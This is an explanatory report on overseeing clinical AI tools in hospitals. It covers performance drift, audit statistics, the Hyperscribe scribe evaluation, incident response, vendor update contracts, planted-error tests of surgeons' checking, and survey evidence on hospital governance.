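Drift is a change in a system's performance over time as patients, data or software change. The chart-summary tool could get worse without its own software changing if a nearby clinic redesigned its letters and the tool no longer found the section on past operations. Medical knowledge can also change. If researchers discover that a common drug raises the risk of bleeding in surgery, leaving that drug out of a summary becomes a serious omission, even if it was acceptable a year earlier.

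Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, recommend separate statistical tests for changes in the data and for falls in performance. Separate tests save clinicians' time because software can detect changes in the data, for example by counting the documents in every record each night, but a clinician has to read a record to know whether its summary is complete. Some changes in the data, such as a slight rise in patients' average age, may also be harmless. Dolin and colleagues describe current monitoring as often manual, sporadic and reactive, and cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

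Scientific American reports that a Penn Medicine algorithm performed worse during the pandemic. A researcher it quotes believes several others did too, and said that many institutions don't routinely monitor how their products perform.

### How a useful alert spoils its own statistics

A predictive model can appear to get worse when clinicians use its predictions to prevent the outcome it predicts. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, use the example of a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Clinicians can offer a patient a follow-up appointment after five days to help prevent a return.

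Suppose the model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would return if nobody intervened. Its positive predictive value is 40%. If follow-up appointments prevent 20 of those returns, the model's apparent positive predictive value falls to 20%.

The same figure can also hide a decline. Suppose that a year later only 20 of every 100 flagged patients would return without help, and that busy staff have stopped offering the appointments. Twenty patients come back, so the monitoring team still sees 20% on the chart, even though the model has become half as good and patients have lost the benefit of the appointments.

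Retraining the model on these results would teach it that patients like the 20 whom the appointments helped rarely return, and it might stop flagging them. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this an outcome feedback loop. A model's effect on care can also distort the statistics in the other direction, by inflating its apparent accuracy. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) cites an alert system that made clinicians more likely to order antibiotics, and quicker to do so. This can inflate accuracy if those orders help to define sepsis, as with Epic's sepsis alerts.

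The clearest remedy is to randomise some patients to follow-up or usual care, then compare the predictions with what happened in each group. This could be fair if the hospital has too few appointments for everyone, but it would be unfair to withhold treatment for suspected sepsis. If the hospital can't randomise patients, it has to record who received the intervention and adjust for it statistically. This works only if the record includes the reasons clinicians treated some patients and not others.

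Feng and colleagues, several of whom work at the FDA, compare monitoring checks on a model's average performance, on its performance in chosen groups, and on whether its predictions are overconfident for any group at all. The stricter checks can detect a problem sooner, but their alarms are harder to interpret.

The chart-summary tool has a similar problem, because surgeons may copy its mistakes into the records that auditors later use to check it. Auditors should therefore check the tool against documents it didn't help to write.

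### How long an audit takes to notice a change

The tool writes 1,000 summaries a week. Suppose clinicians audit 100 of them at random and raise an alarm if they find four or more serious errors. The chance of an alarm is 1 minus the chance of finding zero, one, two or three errors:

chance of k errors = C(100, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

Here p is the true error rate, and C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k summaries from 100. At a rate of 1%, the chances of zero, one, two and three errors are 36.6%, 37.0%, 18.5% and 6.1%, which add up to 98.2%. The alarm therefore sounds in about 2% of weeks, or roughly once a year, even if the error rate stays at 1%.

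If the error rate doubles to 2%, the four chances add up to 85.9%, so the alarm sounds in only about 14% of weeks. The average wait is 1 ÷ 0.141, or about seven weeks. In that time the tool makes about 140 serious errors, 70 more than at the old rate. The audit is much better at detecting a large increase. If the error rate rose to 10%, the alarm would sound in the first week 99% of the time.

A larger sample shortens the wait. In the table, the alarm level rises with the sample size so that false alarms occur in about 2% of weeks. The last row assumes that 80% of serious errors occur in the 20% of patients with scanned letters from other clinics, and that auditors read only those patients' summaries.

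| Weekly audit | Alarm at | Chance of an alarm each week if the rate doubles | Average wait | Clinicians' time at 20 minutes a record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 at random | 4 errors | 14% | 7 weeks | 33 hours |
| 200 at random | 6 errors | 21% | 4.7 weeks | 67 hours |
| 400 at random | 9 errors | 41% | 2.5 weeks | 133 hours |
| 100 targeted | 9 errors | 41% | 2.5 weeks | 33 hours |

Under these assumptions, 100 well-chosen summaries are as useful as 400 random ones. But a targeted audit would miss a new fault that affected only the other 80% of patients, so the hospital should keep part of the sample random. It also needs a way to identify the risky cases. A policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI describes software that estimates in real time how uncertain another model is when it looks for bleeding in brain scans. A similar estimate could direct auditors to doubtful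 summaries, although it would miss errors that the tool makes with high confidence.

The hospital can also make its existing weekly audits more useful by adding up the errors over four weeks. If the error rate has doubled, an alarm set at eight errors in four weeks has a 55% chance of going off, compared with 46% for a weekly alarm set at four errors over the same period. The four-week alarm also gives false alarms in fewer four-week periods, 5% instead of 7%. The weekly alarm is still worth keeping to catch sudden failures.

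Auditing the summaries can take more time than the tool saves. If each summary saves a surgeon five minutes, the tool saves 83 hours a week. The smallest audit takes 33 of those hours, and auditing 400 records would take more than 83. Nigam Shah, the chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, asked in Scientific American whether AI would be viable if it raised the cost of care by 20%.

### The Hyperscribe study

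Canvas Medical has published an unusually detailed account of monitoring its product Hyperscribe, the AI scribe that attributed a father's psychiatric problems to the patient. Shah and colleagues combined expert scoring, user complaints, technical checks and cost tracking, and tested each new version before release.

Twenty clinicians wrote 1,646 rubrics for 823 cases, two for each case. A rubric is a weighted list of what a good note about that visit should contain, and an LLM used the rubrics to score notes. Each rubric's author also picked a best and a worst note, and the team accepted the rubric only if the LLM scored the best note higher every time it scored the two. The team then used each of seven versions of Hyperscribe to generate ten notes per case, about 57,000 in all.

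The median score was 84.0% for the first version. Over the next three versions, the team rewrote the instructions, added safeguards and restructured the software, but the median stayed between 83% and 84%. It rose to 94.7% in the fifth version, when the team switched to newer foundation models (the general-purpose LLMs from OpenAI and Anthropic on which the scribe runs), and stayed about the same in the last two versions. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the largest gain coincided with work done by other companies. Even in the last three versions, about a quarter of notes scored roughly 80% or less, which a hospital would miss if it looked only at the median.

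Users also sent 107 comments between September and December 2025. The share reporting errors fell from 79% to 30%, while the share of positive comments rose from 14% to 45%. Some of this improvement is probably real, since complaints about particular faults dropped after the team fixed them. But the sample is small and came from early adopters, and clinicians who had stopped using the scribe wouldn't have commented. The comments did reveal problems that the rubrics couldn't detect, such as users having to resume a paused recording before they could stop it.

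The clinicians spent 919 hours on the rubrics, and the computing cost about $25,000. Testing another version with the same rubrics costs about $3,600. A hospital could use the same approach to retest a tool after every update.

The study is weaker as evidence that monitoring protects patients. Canvas Medical paid for it, four of its authors were the company's employees or contractors, and others had helped write the rubrics. It didn't measure patient outcomes, so nobody knows whether the rise from 84% to 95% prevented any harm.

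### What NIST found missing

Canvas could change Hyperscribe's instructions and read its logs because it owned the software. A hospital that buys a tool usually can't, and NIST's work suggests that other industries have similar difficulties. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports on three workshops that NIST held in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. It covers all sectors, with a focus on generative AI, and records what practitioners find difficult but gives no guidance on what to do.

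Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories: whether the system works as intended, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the law, and what large-scale effects it has. Participants focused more on human interaction than the published papers did, which may mean researchers have neglected it. For the chart-summary tool, human interaction includes whether surgeons still open the records.

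The most basic gap is a lack of trusted standards for monitoring methods and tools. Participants also described missing performance baselines and too few reliable correct answers to compare outputs with. A hospital can partly fill these last two gaps by keeping its silent-trial results and the records its clinicians have read. It can do less about poor communication between the companies that build a model, those that sell it and those that use it, or about vendors that release new features faster than customers can work out how to monitor them.

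Participants disagreed or were unsure about who should monitor a system and how often. One asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Another said the plan for handling a detected anomaly was unclear. They also warned of the streetlight effect, in which people rely on whatever data are easiest to get. For example, a hospital might report how often the tool was available but not how often it omitted a clot.

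### Handling an incident

Shah and colleagues list "cross-patient data contamination (root cause unclear)" as an example of a complaint that needed longer investigation. If one patient's details enter another's chart, a hospital should treat it as a safety incident from the first report, even if nobody has yet been harmed.

Whoever discovers an incident should save the AI's output immediately. An LLM can give different answers to the same request, so running the tool again may produce a correct summary and make the surgeon's complaint look mistaken. The incident file needs:

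- the exact summary, the time, and the version of the model and its instructions;
- the documents the tool retrieved and any that failed to load;
- what the surgeon saw, checked and told the patient;
- any harm, or how somebody prevented it.

Hyperscribe's team used its logs to trace errors to one stage of the software. If the chart-summary tool leaves out a patient's clot, the hospital needs similar logs to trace the omission to one component. The logs contain patients' information, so the hospital also has to limit who can read them and how long it keeps them.

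Where a hospital should report an incident depends partly on the software's legal status. If a medical device may have caused or contributed to a death, a US hospital must report the death to the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days. If the device may have caused or contributed to a serious injury, the hospital must report the injury to the manufacturer within the same period. Reports of malfunctions that hurt nobody are voluntary. These rules cover the sepsis alert but probably not the chart-summary tool, which is likely to be exempt from device law. The hospital should still report the tool's errors through its own safety system and to the vendor. It could also send them to a patient safety organisation, which collects confidential reports from many hospitals. State law may require a report whatever the software's status, and privacy law also applies if patient information is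 leaked.

Public databases of AI incidents are a poor substitute. Each uses its own criteria, according to a paper that Rao and colleagues cite, and workshop participants said that this kind of monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. It is therefore likely to miss errors such as a line left out of a surgical summary.

The patient should hear about the error promptly, from a clinician she knows, even if the investigation has barely begun. If she hasn't had the operation, the surgeon must repeat the consent talk, because she agreed without knowing her own risk. If she has already developed a second clot, the surgeon could say:

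> Before your operation, we should have told you that your earlier blood clot made another one more likely. We didn't, and I am sorry. A computer program that summarises records left the clot out, and I didn't find it. We have stopped using the program while we investigate. I will call you on Friday to tell you what we know by then.

The statement mentions the program but doesn't blame it for the surgeon's part. Staff should then look for other patients affected by the same problem. If the tool failed to retrieve letters for two weeks, about 2,000 summaries could be incomplete. They should start with patients waiting for surgery, because those patients can still change their minds.

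Not every error justifies stopping the tool. *Keeping an Eye on AI* recommends judging severity by scale, persistence and clinical impact. After one omission from an unreadable scan, the hospital might restrict the tool to patients without scanned letters. The hospital should pause the tool for everyone if an error reached a patient and the cause could affect others, if patients' records have become mixed up, or if the vendor has changed the model without notice. It should use the halting plan that NIST recommends and begin the pause before anyone knows the cause, since an investigation may take weeks.

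### Controlling vendor updates

An update can improve a tool on average and still introduce a new error, so the hospital should treat each significant update as a product it has not yet tested. For a medical device, the FDA may have approved some updates in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Saini and colleagues explain that the manufacturer uses this plan to specify certain future changes and how it will develop, validate and introduce them. FDA guidance also asks for an assessment of the changes' benefits and risks. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

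The maker of a sepsis alert could plan to retrain its model on newer data, provided that sensitivity stays above a stated level. The plan protects patients from a careless update, but the retrained model could meet the sensitivity requirement and still send nurses twice as many alerts. The hospital should ask for a summary of the plan so that it knows which changes to expect, and check the number of alerts after each update.

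The chart-summary tool probably has no such plan because the FDA doesn't review it. The hospital has to rely on its contract, which should require the vendor to:

- give 60 days' notice of any change to the model, its instructions, the search component or the display, and deliver new AI functions switched off;
- provide a test copy, and let the hospital keep or return to the old version for 90 days;
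- report serious errors found at other hospitals within five days;
- supply the logs needed to investigate an incident, and allow the hospital to share what it finds;
- return and delete the hospital's data when the contract ends.

The periods are suggestions. Urgent security repairs can't wait 60 days, so the contract should let the vendor make them immediately, and the hospital should retest the tool afterwards. The vendor may be unable to keep an old version for long if its LLM supplier retires the model. A small hospital may not be able to negotiate all of this, but it can refuse to buy a tool that changes without notice.

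Retesting is faster than the original test if the hospital has kept its work. During the silent trial, clinicians read 500 full records. If they listed the serious risks in each one, a clinician can compare a new summary with the list in perhaps two minutes, so checking all 500 for omissions takes about 17 hours instead of 170. Checking for confabulations takes longer. The hospital shouldn't give the vendor these records, because the vendor could then tune the tool to the test. It should also add recent cases each year.

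The hospital's own changes need the same care, because a new scanner or new record software could affect the tool as much as a new model would. The version log should include these changes so that someone who sees errors rise in March can find out what changed in February.

### Withdrawing a tool

A hospital may withdraw a tool because it harms patients, because the vendor stops supporting it, or because its benefits no longer justify the cost of monitoring it. In an emergency, the patient safety lead pauses the tool the same day, and the committee decides later whether to end its use. Otherwise, the hospital can set a withdrawal date and prepare for it.

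The plan for halting the tool should state in advance who will take over reading the records and how many patients the clinic can see without the tool. The clinic could reserve full reading for patients with long or complicated records and have a nurse ask every patient the three standard questions. At three minutes a patient, the questions would take ten hours a day.

On the day of withdrawal, IT staff disable the tool on the server, because removing only its icon may leave it running. They also check whether other software uses its summaries, such as a system that prepares nurses' handovers. The clinic withdraws the notice that tells patients about the tool. The committee records the date and reason in the inventory, which may help a later committee avoid buying the same product under another name.

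The old summaries should stay in the record because they show what the surgeon saw, but a label should warn staff not to use them as a source. If the hospital withdrew the tool because its summaries left out information, clinicians also need to review patients who consented with its help and haven't yet had surgery. After the hospital has copied any logs that an investigation or lawsuit might need, the vendor deletes the hospital's data and confirms the deletion in writing.

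The audit should continue for a few months after the tool is withdrawn. Clinicians should check what surgeons told patients against the full records. If surgeons miss more serious risks than they did with the summaries, the hospital needs to improve the replacement or reconsider the withdrawal.

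## Measuring whether oversight works

To find out whether oversight prevents harm, a hospital has to count the errors that reach patients and compare that number with an estimate of how many would have reached them under weaker oversight. Minutes and signatures are evidence only that a process exists. A hospital can have a governance committee, a full inventory of its AI tools and a surgeon's signature on every AI-written summary, and patients can still consent to operations without being told about the risk from their earlier blood clots.

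### Why the acceptance rate says so little

To measure how well surgeons check the chart-summary tool, the hospital needs two numbers besides the catch rate:

- **Wrongful override rate:** the share of correct summaries that surgeons change for the worse, for example by deleting a real risk.
- **Review time:** how long a surgeon spends on the summary and its sources before approving it.

Software can more easily record the acceptance rate, which is the share of summaries that surgeons approve unchanged. A 98% rate could mean that the tool makes serious errors in 2% of summaries and surgeons correct them all. It could also mean that the tool makes serious errors in 10% and surgeons correct only a fifth of them, so that eight in every 100 patients have a consent discussion based on a seriously wrong summary.

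Review time is weak evidence that a surgeon checked a summary. A surgeon who approves two pages in 15 seconds hasn't checked them, but a surgeon who keeps them open for nine minutes could be reading carefully or taking a phone call. A log of which source documents the surgeon opened is more useful.

### A test with planted errors

A hospital can measure the catch rate directly by planting errors and counting how many of them surgeons catch. Staff write charts for invented patients and have the tool summarise them. They correct the summaries, then alter some by deleting the mention of a clot or changing "possible clot" to "previous clot". Surgeons review the summaries in a separate copy of the record system, with the same eight minutes they get in clinic.

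Suppose surgeons review 200 of these charts, 50 of which contain one planted error each, and catch 30 errors. The catch rate is 60%, but 50 errors is a small sample. The Wilson formula gives a range for the true rate:

range = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 0.6, n is 50, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, so the range is about 46% to 72%. If the tool makes ten serious errors in a five-day week, about three to five would reach patients. Narrowing the range to five percentage points either side would take about 370 planted errors.

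Even that range is too narrow if only a few surgeons take the test, because results from the same surgeon tend to be similar. Suppose five surgeons review ten errors each, and a tenth of the variation in results comes from differences between surgeons. The 50 errors then provide about as much information as 26 independent ones, and the range widens to about 41% to 76%.

The hospital should also report each type of error separately. For example, surgeons might have caught 22 of 25 planted false statements but only eight of 25 planted omissions. The overall catch rate of 60% would hide that they missed about two-thirds of the omissions.

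The other 150 charts measure how often surgeons wrongly override a good summary. If they spoil nine, the rate is 6%. If 1% of real summaries contain a serious error, then at these rates surgeons reviewing 10,000 summaries would correct 60 of the 100 bad ones and spoil 594 of the 9,900 good ones. Many of the wrongful changes might be harmless, such as adding a risk that doesn't apply, so graders need to rate their severity too.

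The test probably overestimates how well surgeons do in clinic, because they know they are being tested and a quarter of the summaries contain an error, compared with one in 100 in clinic. Making errors rarer would take more of the surgeons' time. The 200 charts now take about 27 hours. To include the same 50 errors, the test would need 1,000 charts and 133 hours if 5% of charts had errors, or 5,000 charts and 667 hours if 1% did.

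The weekly audit checks what surgeons do in practice. If clinicians audit 100 summaries a week and 1% contain a serious error, they will find about 50 errors in a year. The auditor reads the record after the consent talk but before the operation, notes whether the surgeon has corrected the error, and tells the surgeon if not. The sample would take a year to reach the size of the simulation's, but it would come from ordinary clinics.

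### Keeping planted errors away from patients

Nobody should plant an error in a real patient's summary. If the surgeon missed it, the patient would decide based on false information the hospital had deliberately written. Another doctor might also copy the error into a letter before anyone removed it. Promising to correct every planted error before the operation isn't enough, because that relies on one human check to make up for the failure of another. The simulated charts therefore need invented names and a system with no connection to the live record.

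Surgeons should know in advance that the hospital runs these tests, why it does so, and who will see their individual results. They shouldn't know how many errors there are or which charts contain them. Afterwards, each surgeon should see the errors they missed.

The hospital should report results by clinic and keep individual scores out of disciplinary decisions. Surgeons who fear punishment may challenge everything that looks slightly odd, which would raise both the catch rate and the wrongful override rate. If nearly every surgeon misses the same error, the cause is more likely the display or the time allowed than carelessness. A hospital that wants to publish the test as a general finding about surgeons should ask the IRB whether the test counts as research.

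### Measuring the committee

The governance committee needs its own figures, and each of them can look better than it should.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What can flatter it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools in the inventory | Listed tools as a share of all the tools that staff probably use | Counting only the tools that somebody submitted |
| Time to decision | Median days from a complete file to a decision, for each tier | Leaving out requests that are still waiting |
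| Conditions met | Share of conditions met by their deadline, with evidence | Setting conditions that are easy to meet |
| Tools restricted or withdrawn | Number, reasons, and days from the trigger to the action | Counting tools that nobody used anyway |

A hospital doesn't know which AI tools its inventory has missed, but it can estimate the share it has captured by comparing the inventory with a second list. Suppose the inventory contains 60 tools, and a separate search of purchase records and network traffic finds 40, of which 30 are in the inventory. The inventory has captured three-quarters of the second list, so the hospital probably uses about 80 tools in total. This estimate assumes that the two lists are independent, which may not hold if both tend to miss the same tools, such as a free chatbot on a doctor's phone.

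The number of withdrawals is as ambiguous as the acceptance rate. A committee that has withdrawn none of its 40 tools in three years may have chosen them well or may never have reviewed them again. Counting how often a monitoring figure crossed its trigger, and how often the responsible person acted in time, is more informative. The hospital can also hold a drill in which the patient safety lead asks IT staff, without warning, to switch off a copy of the tool. If this takes four days because nobody knows who has the password, the plan for halting the tool does not work in practice.

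The hospital's board should see these figures alongside the tools' results. *Governing AI in Ontario hospitals* (Watts, Newell and Ip, 2026), a law firm's guide for hospital directors, proposes a management report twice a year, a fuller annual report, and notice of any serious incident within 48 hours. Its template for the annual report separates the performance of clinical AI from compliance with the governance process, which makes it easier to notice a tool that performs badly despite good compliance.

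### How many hospitals test and monitor their models

The newest national figures on testing come from the 2024 American Hospital Association survey. Chang and colleagues reported them for hospitals that use predictive AI:

| Evaluation on the hospital's or its system's own data | At least a few models | All or most models | All or most, hospitals in a system | All or most, independent hospitals |
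|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 76% | 41% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 62% | 31% |
| Monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% | 62% | 38% |

Testing had become more thorough since 2023, when 63% of these hospitals checked all or most of their models for accuracy and 44% for bias. The share that tested any model barely changed, so the improvement came mainly from hospitals that already tested some models and began testing more. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* gives nearly identical percentages, but they come from the same survey, so they aren't independent confirmation.

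The survey covered whether hospitals had evaluated their models, but not what they found or did next. A hospital that tested its sepsis alert, found that the alert missed most cases and left it running would count as having evaluated it. About half of the hospitals responded, and usually one person answered for each. Of those respondents, 15% didn't know whether their hospital had checked its models for accuracy, 21% didn't know about bias, and 18% didn't know about monitoring.

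There are no matching figures for generative AI. In the American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025), hospitals had to state for what share of their generative tools they held information on development and testing, and for what share clinicians could see that information. Richwine and colleagues used the survey to report how many hospitals had adopted AI but did not report how many had tested it.

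A hospital can also have a committee without having rules that people follow. HIT Consultant (2025) reports a poll in which only 29% of hospitals had AI policies in force covering the inventory and sign-off, while 48% were still drafting them. The poll came from a market research firm, Black Book Research, and deserves less weight than the national survey, but it suggests that some of the two-thirds of hospitals with a dedicated AI committee may have given that committee few rules to enforce.

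### How often ethicists take part

For *Environment scan of generative AI infrastructure for clinical and translational science* (January 2025), Idnay, Xu and colleagues surveyed leaders at US research institutions that receive federal funding to turn laboratory findings into treatments. They invited 64 institutions and received 36 complete responses. Practice may have changed since publication.

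Of the 36 institutions, 13 (36%) involved an ethicist in decisions about generative AI, and 10 (28%) involved an ethics committee. Seven (19%) involved neither, and six respondents (17%) weren't sure. By comparison, 94% of the institutions involved senior leaders, and 28 had a formal committee or task force for generative AI. None of the institutions without a formal committee involved patients or community representatives.

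These are some of the best-equipped medical institutions in the country, so ethicists are probably less involved elsewhere. But 27 of them were still experimenting with generative AI, and some may have planned to bring in an ethicist before wider use. The survey didn't measure whether an ethicist's presence changed any decision. A hospital could measure this by counting the ethicist's recommendations that the committee adopted and checking whether those changes reduced errors or complaints.

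### Guidance and certification from the Joint Commission and CHAI

Outside bodies now offer hospitals standards for comparison. The Joint Commission is the largest accreditor of US health care organisations. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) is a membership body of health systems, patient groups and technology companies. They published joint guidance on 17 September 2025. Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, summarise its seven elements:

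1. AI policies and a governance structure that keeps the hospital's governing body informed
2. Privacy and transparency, including telling patients when AI directly affects their care
3. Data security and limits on how others may use exported data
4. Continuing checks on quality, scaled to how close a tool is to decisions about care
5. Voluntary, blinded reporting of safety events to an independent organisation
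6. Assessment of risks and bias
7. Education and training

Reporting safety events could do the most to connect governance with harm. If 50 hospitals reported omissions by the same chart-summary tool, they might find a fault that had looked like bad luck at each hospital. But voluntary reports can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many errors went unreported or unnoticed.

The guidance is voluntary. CHAI (2025) predicted in the announcement that the partnership would improve health outcomes, but cited no study that had tested the guidance on patients.

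CHAI's governance playbooks followed in June 2026 and add practical detail. According to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*, they cover eight subjects, including policy, staffing, risk assessment and suppliers. CHAI developed them with more than 100 health care organisations, from academic centres to community clinics, which makes it more likely that hospitals can follow the advice. CHAI would still need to compare results at hospitals with and without the playbooks to find out whether following the advice makes patients safer.

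The Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification in the same month. It assesses governance, data management, risk and bias reduction, monitoring, and transparency and training. Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026) gives examples of what the Joint Commission may examine, such as a written policy on permitted uses and a plan for addressing bias. The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026) notes that the certification covers organisations and does not evaluate individual products or decide which uses are appropriate.

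A certified hospital could therefore still have a chart-summary tool that omits too many clots, and a vendor shouldn't present a customer's certificate as evidence for its product. The certification is also too new for anyone to know whether it improves patient outcomes. Comparing certified hospitals with others won't show whether it does, because hospitals that apply are likely to have more staff and better safety records already. In a fairer test, researchers would take hospitals that want the certification, randomly choose which of them get help to prepare for it first, and follow them all.

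### A maturity model with a weakest-link rule

A maturity model sorts organisations into levels by how developed their practices are. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* (Hussein, Zink and colleagues, 2026) presents one called HAIRA, built from a review of published frameworks. The abstract gives the number of frameworks as 35, but the results describe 29 articles.

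HAIRA has five levels. Hospitals at level 1 rely on vendors' claims, while those at level 5 are academic centres that set standards for others. It covers seven areas: organisational structure, defining the problem, evaluating outside products, developing models, validating them, deployment and monitoring. A hospital's level is the highest whose minimum standard it meets in all seven areas. To reach level 3, for example, it needs a named body with power to decide, documented local validation with checks on different groups of patients, and live monitoring with a way to report incidents. A hospital with everything except the monitoring stays at level 2.

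The weakest-link rule is better than an average, because an excellent committee can't make up for having nobody check the summaries. The model is less useful for judging whether a practice works, because a hospital scores each item only as present or absent. An audit that detects a doubled error rate in one week gets the same score as one that takes seven weeks.

Nobody has shown that patients fare better at HAIRA level 4 than at level 2. Hussein and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence on whether governance frameworks improve outcomes, and they call for randomised trials. Until such trials are done, a hospital can use HAIRA to find missing safeguards but shouldn't treat its level as a safety rating.

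### Small hospitals and shared review

Testing differs more between independent hospitals and members of larger systems than between small and large hospitals. In 2024, 65% of hospitals with fewer than 100 beds checked all or most of their predictive models for accuracy, compared with 74% of those with 400 or more. That gap of nine percentage points compares with 35 between independent and system hospitals. These comparisons don't adjust for other differences between the hospitals. A plausible explanation is that a system can employ one team to evaluate models for all its members, and the survey counted evaluations on the system's data.

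Richwine and colleagues found that critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly remote, were eight percentage points less likely than other hospitals to use predictive AI after adjustment, but found no clear difference for generative AI. Some of these hospitals may therefore be acquiring LLMs faster than they are adding the staff to test them.

Limited funding is part of the problem. In the Black Book poll, the typical large health system planned to spend 6.8% of its 2026 IT quality or safety budget on AI governance, while the typical small hospital planned to spend 2.3% of a smaller budget (Advisory Board, 2025).

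A small hospital where the tool writes ten summaries a day has to check as many as a large one where it writes 200. To rule out a serious error rate above 1%, reviewers have to read 300 summaries and find no serious errors, which takes about 100 hours. At ten a day, the small hospital would have to read everything the tool wrote for six weeks.

Most proposals for closing the gap involve scaling the work down or sharing it. Watts and colleagues recommend that every hospital have the same governance components, scaled to suit the hospital. Conteh and colleagues also want governance that can scale with a hospital's resources. Richwine and colleagues point to the Health AI Partnership, which runs a network to help hospitals implement AI. They also suggest that the federal Rural Health Transformation Program could help rural hospitals build capacity.

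Hospitals can share the questions they put to a vendor, the vendor's answers, grading instructions and a library of simulated charts. One hospital could write the 200 charts for the planted-error test and 20 others could use them. Pooling the results of local validation is riskier. If six hospitals each read 50 summaries and find no serious errors, the serious-error rate across the group is probably below 1%, but each hospital's own 50 summaries are still compatible with a rate of about 6% there. A hospital whose old records are mostly scanned letters could have a serious problem that doesn't show in the pooled figure.

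Each hospital also has to measure how often its own surgeons catch errors. A small hospital could borrow the charts and have three surgeons spend an afternoon reviewing them. The result would be imprecise, but it could show that the surgeons miss nearly every omission.

### A study that could show benefit

Most existing research can't separate the effect of oversight from other differences between hospitals. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Hospital Quality Management, Patient Safety*, a systematic review, found that most empirical studies took place at one or a few hospitals, and that several papers discussed frameworks instead of measuring improvements in quality.

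A staggered rollout, or stepped-wedge trial, would give better evidence. Suppose 12 hospitals already use the chart-summary tool with ordinary sign-off. They agree to strengthen oversight by adding the nurse's three questions, a weekly audit, and planted-error tests with feedback. The hospitals start this package in random order.

| Hospitals | Months 1–3 | Months 4–6 | Months 7–9 | Months 10–12 | Months 13–15 |
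|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | Usual | Stronger | Stronger | Stronger | Stronger |
| D, E, F | Usual | Usual | Stronger | Stronger | Stronger |
| G, H, I | Usual | Usual | Usual | Stronger | Stronger |
| J, K, L | Usual | Usual | Usual | Usual | Stronger |

The staggered start helps researchers avoid the common mistake of crediting new oversight with an improvement that had another cause. If the vendor improves the model in month 5, errors will fall at every hospital, and researchers running a simple before-and-after study at hospital A might credit the new package. With a staggered start, they can compare hospital A with hospitals that received the same update but hadn't yet changed their oversight. They still have to adjust for the date, because more of the months with stronger oversight come late in the study.

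The main outcome could be the share of patients whose consent discussion left out a serious risk recorded in their chart. Reviewers who don't know which kind of oversight was in place would compare a sample of charts with recordings of the discussions, made with permission. They would note any omission and then tell the surgeon before the operation, so that no patient is left uninformed for the sake of the study.

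If the package cut such omissions from 4% to 2%, an ordinary trial would need about 1,140 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the change. The staggered trial would need more, because patients at the same hospital tend to receive similar care. If blood clots were the main outcome instead, even an ordinary trial would need about 35,000 patients in each group to detect a fall from 1% to 0.8%. Omissions are also a reasonable main outcome in their own right, because a patient who never hears about her own risk has lost something even if her operation goes well.

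The trial wouldn't show which part of the package helped, but the hospitals could later test the parts separately, starting with the nurse's questions because they are the cheapest. The researchers should also record how many patients each clinic sees. If surgeons miss fewer risks only because they see a third fewer patients, the longer wait for appointments may harm others.
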